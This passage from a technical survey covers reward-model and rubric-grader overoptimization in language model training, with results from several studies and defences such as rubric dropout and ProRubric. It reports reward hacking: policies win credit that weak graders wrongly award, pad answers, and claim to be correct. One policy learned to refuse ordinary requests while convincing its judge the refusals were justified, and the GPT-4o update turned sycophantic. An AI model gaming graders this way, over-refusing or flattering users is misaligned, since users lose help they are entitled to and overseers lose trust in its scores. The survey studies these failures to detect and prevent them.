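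The growth suggests that the policy moved towards responses that some of the models overrated. But all five models learned from the same reversed labels, so they may share errors that this measure can't reveal. Best-of-n selection by the average score led to overoptimization with the reversed labels but not with the clean ones, so averaging five graders evidently did not remove all the effects of the label errors.

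An overoptimization curve shows the combined effect of different grader errors. The gap between proxy reward and gold labels may come from chance patterns in the training labels, a grader too small for the task, or unfamiliar responses, and these causes need different remedies. Collecting new labels would replace the chance patterns but wouldn't fix errors caused by the grader's size. Some studies, such as that of Mahmoud and colleagues, locate the errors more precisely by comparing verdicts on individual criteria.

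### The same curve without a separate grader

Some methods train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no reward model and no new responses to grade. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of the KL constraint. For the gold label, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

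For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a loose constraint, the policies did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO barely deteriorated at all. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the results don't show that the logarithmic form is better.

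Without a grader to query, the errors must come from the preference data and from how the policy generalizes beyond them. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses to one prompt. The data contain two contradictory labels, one favoring the first response over the second and one the reverse. Any policy that gives those two responses equal probability satisfies the DPO objective. One such policy gives each of them 50%, and another gives both zero and puts all its probability on the third response, which appears in no comparison. Random annotation mistakes produce contradictory labels like these, so in this setting too they can push a policy in a particular direction.

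### How far the preference data can carry a policy

The 2022 study left open how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

Their derivation treats the gold rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within the KL divergence budget K can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and, in this model, give no information about any others. The best possible outcome is to pick the best of those 2M, which is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above the average. A further factor accounts for only some of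 the responses in the data being relevant to a given prompt.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and Qwen3 graders of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest grader, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. These results are stronger evidence against fast growth than for either logarithmic form over the other, although statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger graders.

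Returns diminish steeply on this formula. Raising M from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

The results support the early rise with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ that Gao and colleagues found. The results also give a stopping rule, which is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimizing less leaves possible gains unused, and optimizing more risks a decline.

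In the formula, the gain levels off once K exceeds log M, so the formula doesn't explain why gold reward declines. The ideal grader in the proof scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. On average, its scores are neither too high nor too low under any policy, so optimizing harder never lowers the expected gold reward. Expected gold reward can fall only if the grader's scores are too high for the responses that optimization selects, and ordinary reward model training doesn't rule this out.

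Aouad and colleagues repeated the test for the two smaller graders with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the clean ones. They drew the noise once and kept it fixed during training. The same trend explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, slightly less than with clean labels. In theory the noise averages out when there are enough comparisons, as in the example of the tables, but the similar trend doesn't show that the noise was harmless at any particular amount of data. All these tests selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so nobody has checked the formula on a policy that changes during reinforcement learning.

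### A gold score that rises for the wrong reason

In the riddle example, the best of 30,000 samples was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge". The gold model's scores are correct by definition when measuring how well a small grader imitates it, but they can still be wrong about the riddle. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their design, since their curves leave out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

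Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how large that mismatch can become in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a language model that reasons in writing before giving a score from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models as graders to imitate its scores. Some graders gave a score directly, while others reasoned first. The reasoning graders were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. Each grader's scores then served as the reward for training policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

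For every policy trained with a direct grader, the proxy reward climbed to or near its maximum, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger graders delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. Policies trained with the reasoning graders kept improving on the gold score, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

| Grader | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score in policy training |
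|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | rises, then falls |
| 14B, direct, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | high at the end |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | high at the end |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | rises, then falls |

Agreement with the gold judge, measured as Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance) multiplied by 100, didn't predict whether training succeeded. The direct grader with rubrics agreed with the gold judge more than either successful grader did, but the policies trained with it ended with low gold scores.

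Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 responses from the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning grader. In every one, the policy declined an ordinary request and added text that led the gold judge to treat the refusal as correct and well justified. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to counter this, without success.

An independent benchmark did not reveal the problem either. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares responses with those of a baseline model, this policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Policies trained from Qwen models scored lower, so the result depends on the starting model. Still, an 8-billion-parameter policy produced responses that misled two much larger judges, one of which had played no direct part in its training. This resembles the adversarial effect that Gao, Schulman and Hilton did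 not expect from the models of 2022.

### Errors that the grader and the gold judge share

A gold judge's errors matter little if they are unrelated to the grader's, but errors the two share inflate the gold score. For example, the proxy score might be $V+S+P$ and the gold score $V+S+Q$, where V is true quality, S is an error common to both, and P and Q are separate errors. If all four are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, choosing the best of 1,000 responses by the proxy score raises true quality by 1.87 on average and the gold score by 3.74. The gold score rises twice as much because the selection favours high values of S but not of Q.

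Shared errors are a likely reason why learning from the gold judge's reasoning made such a difference. A grader that closely imitates the gold judge's reasoning probably picks up its weaknesses too, so a policy that exploits them will also score well with the gold judge. Liu and colleagues found that more extensive reasoning in the grader led to higher gold scores. This fits the shared-error explanation, but also the simpler one that such graders are more accurate.

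A study of creative writing found the opposite ranking of graders. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, which gives verdicts without reasoning, on pairs of Reddit stories labeled by readers' votes. They trained smaller Qwen3 graders on the judge's verdicts, then used those graders to train policies with an online form of DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs for the grader to compare.

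Graders that reasoned before scoring agreed with the gold judge more often than graders that scored directly, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with direct graders reached a higher peak gold rating. When the grader and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's Elo rating peaked at 961 with the direct grader and 803 with the reasoning grader. The policy trained with the reasoning grader then fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a policy graded by an ordinary reasoning model that had not been trained on the gold labels.

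In both studies, the graders that worked most like the gold judge trained the policies that the gold judge rated highest. Neither study isolates this similarity as the cause. In the creative writing experiments, the two kinds of grader also differed in how they were trained, the direct ones by imitation and the reasoning ones by reinforcement.

The gold judge for the stories agreed with readers' votes on 79% of new pairs of human-written stories. Raychev and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish how reliable the judge is on stories a policy writes after hundreds of training steps. They rechecked some of the results with a different learned judge, but the outcome was inconclusive.

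## Rubric training runs checked by stronger graders

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the training grader's verdicts on each criterion with those of stronger graders throughout four training runs, so they could tell which verdicts caused the gap between proxy and gold scores.

### Two graders and a panel

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model that costs more to run. All other settings were the same. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and the panel's reward credits a criterion only if all three models judge that the response meets it.

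Before training, they compared several possible graders' verdicts on the untrained model's responses with the panel's majority vote. The table gives percentages of all verdicts.

| Grader | Agrees: medicine | Agrees: science | Wrongly credits: medicine | Wrongly credits: science | Wrongly rejects: medicine | Wrongly rejects: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
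| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 | 84.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The panel's scores suggest that the untrained model met about 30% of the criteria. If so, GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate was about 15% in medicine and 28% in science, and its false negative rate was about 23% in medicine and 15% in science. Its Youden's J was then about 0.6 in both subjects, compared with a little over 0.8 for GPT-OSS-120B. If the errors were random, training with either grader should push the policy towards meeting the criteria, but more slowly with GPT-4o-mini.

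### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer 300 test prompts. They then looked at the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$E=\frac{\sum w\,N\,R}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria of all test prompts. $w$ is the criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $R$ is 1 if all three panel members grade the criterion as unmet.

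Suppose the policy's earlier kettle answer earned credit only for mentioning citric acid (weight 0.3). The new answer also earns credit for giving the ratio of vinegar to water (1.0) and for saying to unplug the kettle and rinse it twice (0.7). The panel confirms the ratio credit but unanimously rejects the unplug-and-rinse credit, because the answer never mentions unplugging. The exploitation rate is 0.7/1.7, or 41%. The calculation excludes the citric acid criterion because the earlier answer had already earned credit for it. If even one panel member had accepted the unplug-and-rinse criterion, the rate would be zero.

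Unlike the false positive rate, the exploitation rate is a share of what the policy has just gained.

| Subject | Training grader | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | rises from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | rises from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training reward kept rising in both subjects. The panel's reward in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the training and panel rewards stayed close. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini, received higher panel rewards than the 7-billion-parameter policy, but their exploitation rates also started near 39%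 and rose by about 25 points.

The exploitation rate can rise because the policy gains more false credit or because it gains less true credit. If a policy gains 100 points of true credit and 64 of false credit in one interval, the rate is 39%. If it later gains 64 points of false credit but only 34 of true credit, the rate is 65%, although it is exploiting the grader no faster than before. The panel's reward levelled off, which suggests that smaller true gains explain part of the rise.

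The figures for GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training grader, are harder to interpret because it agreed with experts about as well as the panel members did. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 for agreement, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. Some of the credit that the panel rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may therefore have been deserved.

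HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the grader, provides a check from outside the panel. The untrained model scored 21.4%. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. The paper describes this drop as a loss of 25% of the gain, but the loss calculated from its scores is 19%. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450. By this measure, the policy trained with the weaker grader plateaued and declined slightly, but still ended well above its starting point.

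### What the grader wrongly credits

The training grader wrongly gave credit 53,447 times across the four runs, by the panel's standard. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence for each case explaining why the grader had made the error, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into categories. The kettle examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of wrong credit | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The response meets only part of a criterion | 36.0% | It says to rinse twice but not to unplug the kettle |
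| The grader infers something the response doesn't state | 34.6% | It says "once the kettle has cooled", and the grader assumes someone unplugged it |
| The grader accepts something related but different | 29.4% | It suggests lemon juice where the criterion asks for citric acid |

The most common error, at 32.9% of cases, was crediting a criterion that required two things when the response contained only one. Every grader had explicit instructions to reject the criterion in that case.

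GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type hardly differed between the two graders, between subjects or over the course of training. In the experiments with planted biases, the policy converged on one word or phrase. Here it seems to have written more and more responses that came close to meeting criteria, which searching for a suspicious phrase would not reveal. The proportions may have been stable partly because the same two models explained and sorted every case.

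*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes responses that earned credit by claiming to be correct, much like the self-praise that Wang and colleagues deliberately rewarded in CHERRL. *OPD Before RL* regraded the responses with instructions to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text for every content criterion marked as met. After 600 steps in one run, all eight responses received full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups. In those groups, the rubric score gives the policy nothing to learn from, even if some responses are much better than others.

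### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Measuring the exploitation rate requires running three expensive models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper diagnostic, the self-internalization gap, which requires only the policy and the rubric. Computing it takes three steps.

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts.
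2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each response, once with the rubric in view and once without it.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second and average over all the responses.

The result is usually negative, because responses written with the rubric in view are less likely without it. A value of −0.5 means that a token is typically about 0.6 times as likely without the rubric. As the value approaches zero, the policy's ordinary responses become more like those it writes with the rubric in view.

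Those responses make a good target. In medicine, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it was shown the rubric, twice the highest score that the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached without it. The model could already do much of what the criteria required, so training mainly had to teach it what graders would look for.

The gap followed the panel's reward closely in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, but the training reward did not reflect this change. For the three policy sizes, stopping where the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward. The diagnostic therefore finds the right time to stop, but stopping late lost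 little reward in these runs.

The self-internalization gap adds the policy's own interpretation of the rubric, which a training record lacks. It would presumably miss any fault that also appears in responses written with the rubric in view. It also uses the rubric as the standard, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

### When the rubric is incomplete

To test for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses from the final medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to those from the untrained model. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of 500 prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they were not.

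| | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight goes to criteria for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% goes to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share of disclaimer criteria met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, and responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

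Longer responses contained more claims, including more wrong ones. But when the policy met more presence criteria on a given prompt, the proportion of its claims that were wrong did not change. The policy seems to have become less accurate mainly because it made more claims.

The size of the reversal depends on what the judges were told to value. Their instructions were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's short answers. The reversal was weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Responses to those prompts grew by only two thirds, which is a more likely reason than HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which Mahmoud and colleagues link to the smaller drop. The ratings didn't use those rubrics, and the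 policy hadn't trained on them.

Grader errors and rubric omissions both contributed to the decline. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Using the better grader therefore reduced the decline by more than half in both subjects. Better rubrics also help: Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written using reference answers, and 32.0 when trained on rubrics written without them.

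### Adding up the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal but attributes much of it to adding up criteria. In a weighted sum, easy criteria can make up for a missed essential one. When asked about a baby with a fever, a policy trained this way wrote almost 11,000 characters. The answer failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text.

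The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical prompts and repeated the main runs with three random seeds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the models on coverage (the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria) and appropriateness (the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on). Training Qwen3-4B raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In repeat runs with regular checkpoints, most of the fall came in the first 50 steps.

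The researchers found the incentive before training, when they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning added 1.1, which gives an idea of the noise.

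Their remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. A response gets a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose the kettle rubric puts the ratio and unplug-and-rinse criteria in one group with a combined weight of 1.7, and leaves citric acid on its own. An answer that omits the ratio but meets the other two criteria scores 1.0 out of 2.0, or 0.50, under the weighted sum, but 0.3 out of 2.0, or 0.15, with grouping. Each group also has a failure clause, which withholds the group's credit if the response does something unacceptable, such as delaying urgent care.

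| Training of Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, responses 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, important criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion for appropriateness added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
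| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, appropriateness criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so how criteria are combined matters. A single overall score, which Gunjal and colleagues had also tried, did as well as ProRubric. Shortening the responses or changing the weights hardly helped.

But these results also support the explanation that the rubrics were incomplete. Under the ordinary weighted sum, adding one criterion for whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking raised appropriateness by 8.2 points. Grouping the original criteria raised it by 8.9 points. The gain from the new criterion is not surprising, because it carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight and covered nearly what the physicians' criteria measure. Combining the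 new criterion with ProRubric worked better than either alone.

None of these policies matched the untrained model's appropriateness. ProRubric still sums the scores of its groups, so adding material can raise the reward, and its responses were more than three times as long as the untrained model's. A light KL penalty helped. With a weight of 0.01, the ProRubric policy scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the policy trained on the weighted sum with the same penalty.

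Supervised training avoided the loss. The researchers fine-tuned the untrained model on a ready-made set of responses, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the HealthBench score matched ProRubric's. Picking the best of six optimizes for the rubric much less strongly than 300 steps of reinforcement learning, which may be why the same kind of rubric caused no such loss here. At the larger size, however, the fine-tuned model lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while the models trained by reinforcement learning on rubrics gained about seven.

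The effect also depends on the subject. Training on the weighted sum lowered a general measure of appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing. Science rubrics mostly require derivations, which a policy can't provide by just naming things, so grouping the original criteria recovered little of the loss in science.

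### Dropping criteria at random

Changing the rubric at every training step is another possible defence. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first measured how badly ordinary training goes wrong. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they graded responses to new prompts with both GPT-4o-mini and their gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, and the science test was ResearchQA.

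The 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score rose to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then, every science response ran to the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Yang and colleagues also report an overclaim fraction, the share of all criteria that the proxy judge credits and the gold judge rejects. At step 600 it was 41.5% in medicine and 43.4% in science, while the opposite error made up 2.5% and 0.1%. The gold judge rejected 51.3% of criteria in medicine and 54.0% in science, so by its standard the proxy judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited about four in five unmet criteria in both subjects.

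Rubric dropout randomly removes a fraction of each rubric's criteria from the reward, with a new selection at every step. All responses in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. The dropout is meant to stop a trick that satisfies one criterion from earning reward every time.

On average, dropping a fraction $f$ of the criteria multiplies each response's lead over its group by $1-f$, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely cancels that factor, so undeserved credit receives about the same average advantage as before. Dropout also adds noise, and it adds more when a response's lead comes from fewer criteria. Suppose one response is 0.30 ahead of its group because of a single criterion, and another is 0.03 ahead on each of ten. With half the criteria dropped, both have an average lead of 0.15, but the standard deviation of that lead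 is 0.15 for the first response and about 0.05 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks, though they call the explanation an intuition.

The table gives average gold scores between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy and test | No dropout: peak | No dropout: late | 30% dropped: late | 50% dropped: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
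| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Scores late in training were usually higher with dropout, and the overclaim fraction was lower in every setting. The gains were largest on criteria about substance, such as comparisons and limitations in science. Dropping 60% of the criteria, which was tested only in medicine, did slightly worse than dropping none.

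Dropout did not stop the decline. In science, the largest policy lost 16 to 18 points after its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Peak scores barely changed, so a run without dropout that was stopped at its peak would have beaten the late average of every dropout run in the table. Finding that peak requires a gold judge or a diagnostic like the self-internalization gap, so dropout is most useful when neither is available.

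The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because nearly every setting had only one run. The exception, the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine with half the criteria dropped, had two. One scored 26.2, three points above ordinary training and the largest gain reported in medicine, while the other scored 23.1, showing no gain.

Many rubrics also contain several criteria that test for the same thing in different words. If dropout removes each of three duplicate criteria with a probability of one half, all three disappear only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised late gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain again comes from the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine, but comparing the other pair of runs gives a loss of 1.1 points. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most lowered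 the late gold score in medicine to 27.0, below the score from ordinary training.

### How independent the evidence is

These studies agree that rubric training can raise the proxy reward while other measures of quality fall. However, their evidence overlaps because they all trained Qwen models on RubricHub rubrics, at least for medicine, so a weakness in that collection would affect every study. Two used GPT-4o-mini as a grader, which cheap newer graders such as GPT-5-nano clearly outperform in the panel comparison. The largest model trained had 32 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once, and their confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test prompts.

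The reference graders are also language models, and the choice of model can change the conclusion. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared responses from the untrained and trained models without a rubric. When they had a clear preference in medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's response 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it 1% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 90%, because only DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the longer science answers complete enough to justify their length.

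A judge related to the training grader can also hide much of the damage. When a model from the training grader's family scored appropriateness, the measured fall was 8.2 points instead of 28.1. Using graders from several families reduces this risk, but difficult criteria remain difficult for all of them. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. Balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%.

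### The GPT-4o rollback

Consistent bias in feedback has also affected a widely used product. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, its standard evaluations looked good and a small group of test users liked the model, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The user test relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new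 reward, so it probably shared the bias. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began reversing it three days later. It called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

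## How grader accuracy changes as the policy changes

Most of the graders in these experiments are frozen, so they score a given response much the same way throughout training. Their error rates can still change, because an error rate is an average over the responses the policy produces, and training changes those responses.

### Drift and selection

Suppose 90% of a policy's wrong answers to a problem are hesitant, and the grader accepts 10% of them. The other 10% are confident, and the grader accepts 60% of those. Its false positive rate is then 15%.

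This mixture can change for reasons unrelated to the grader's mistakes. For example, the policy may learn to write longer solutions because they are more often correct. If nobody tested the grader on long solutions, its error rate on them could be higher or lower than 15%, and it might wrongly reject more of the correct ones. This kind of drift into unfamiliar responses doesn't inherently raise or lower the error rate.

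Training shifts the policy's wrong answers towards those that the grader accepts. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the tilting formula multiplies the odds of a confident wrong answer relative to a hesitant one by $e^{(0.6-0.1)/0.1}$, or about 148. Confident answers then make up 94% of the wrong ones, and the false positive rate is 57%, although the grader's acceptance rate for each kind of answer has not changed.

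The idealized dynamics behind the covariance identity give a general rule. Let $e(y)$ be the chance that the grader accepts response $y$. For a single prompt and no KL penalty,

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{FPR}}{dt}=\operatorname{Var}\big(e(y)\mid y\text{ is wrong}\big)$$

where FPR is the false positive rate. A variance can't be negative, so selection alone never lowers this rate. The same argument applied to right answers shows that the true positive rate also rises, so selection reduces false negatives. If errors are purely random, every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance, the variance is zero and the false positive rate stays where it was. An error rate measured before training is therefore a safe guide only for random errors.

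As the policy learns to solve the easy problems, a larger share of its wrong answers comes from hard ones, where the grader may also be less reliable.

### Refitting a reward model to new responses

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain the fall in gold scores under heavy optimization as a result of drift. A reward model usually learns from comparisons between responses that the starting policy wrote. Let $\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$ be the expected prediction error of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on responses from the policy at stage $i$. With unlimited data, ordinary training finds the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimize $\mathcal{L}_1$. The policy at stage $i$ needs the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize $\mathcal{L}_i$, and by definition

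$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta^\circ)\ge\mathcal{L}_i(\theta^*)$$

Statisticians call this change in inputs covariate shift. It does lasting harm when the model is too simple to be right everywhere, because fitting it then favors accuracy on some inputs over others, and more data from the starting policy won't change which inputs those are.

For example, suppose the true quality of an answer is $x(4-x)$, where $x$ is its length in hundreds of words, so quality peaks at 200 words. A reward model that can only fit a straight line is trained on answers whose lengths are spread evenly around 100 words. It learns to add 2 points for each extra hundred words, which is right on average for those answers. When the policy's answers reach 300 words, extra length lowers quality at a rate of about 2 points per hundred words, but the reward model still adds 2.

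The proposed correction reuses the old comparisons and gives more weight to those that resemble the current policy's responses. A comparison between a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ receives the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w)\,\pi_i(y_l)}{\pi_1(y_w)\,\pi_1(y_l)}$$

where $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $\pi_i$ the current one. If both responses have become ten times as likely, the comparison counts 100 times. In the length example, the comparisons between unusually long answers would dominate, and the refitted line would slope downwards. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the refitted model approaches the best one for the current policy as the data grow, provided the weights have an upper limit. The possible error grows in proportion to that limit.

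The first test of the method used a toy problem in which an action is a point in a square. The reward model's accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then declined. With three rounds of refitting, the policy came close to the optimum.

They then trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, with a large reward model supplying the gold labels. Over three random seeds with a 1-billion-parameter model, this gold model preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset for 62.9% of posts with ordinary PPO and 73.6% with the corrected method. The gains on a chatbot task were smaller, about three points for each of two models.

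Weights for whole responses can be very large, so the language model experiments raise them to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of one million into 1.014, so the refitted reward model is trained on almost the same data as the old one. The method also makes other changes, and a comparison using one seed separates their effects.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
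| PPO, with the value function and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the KL penalty measured from a more recent policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point of the KL penalty accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The covariate-shift argument is sound, but these results are weak evidence that reweighting repairs a language model's grader. Also, if the policy discovers a trick that none of the old responses contained, reweighting the old comparisons won't expose it, so new labels are needed.

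### A weaker judge, tracked during training

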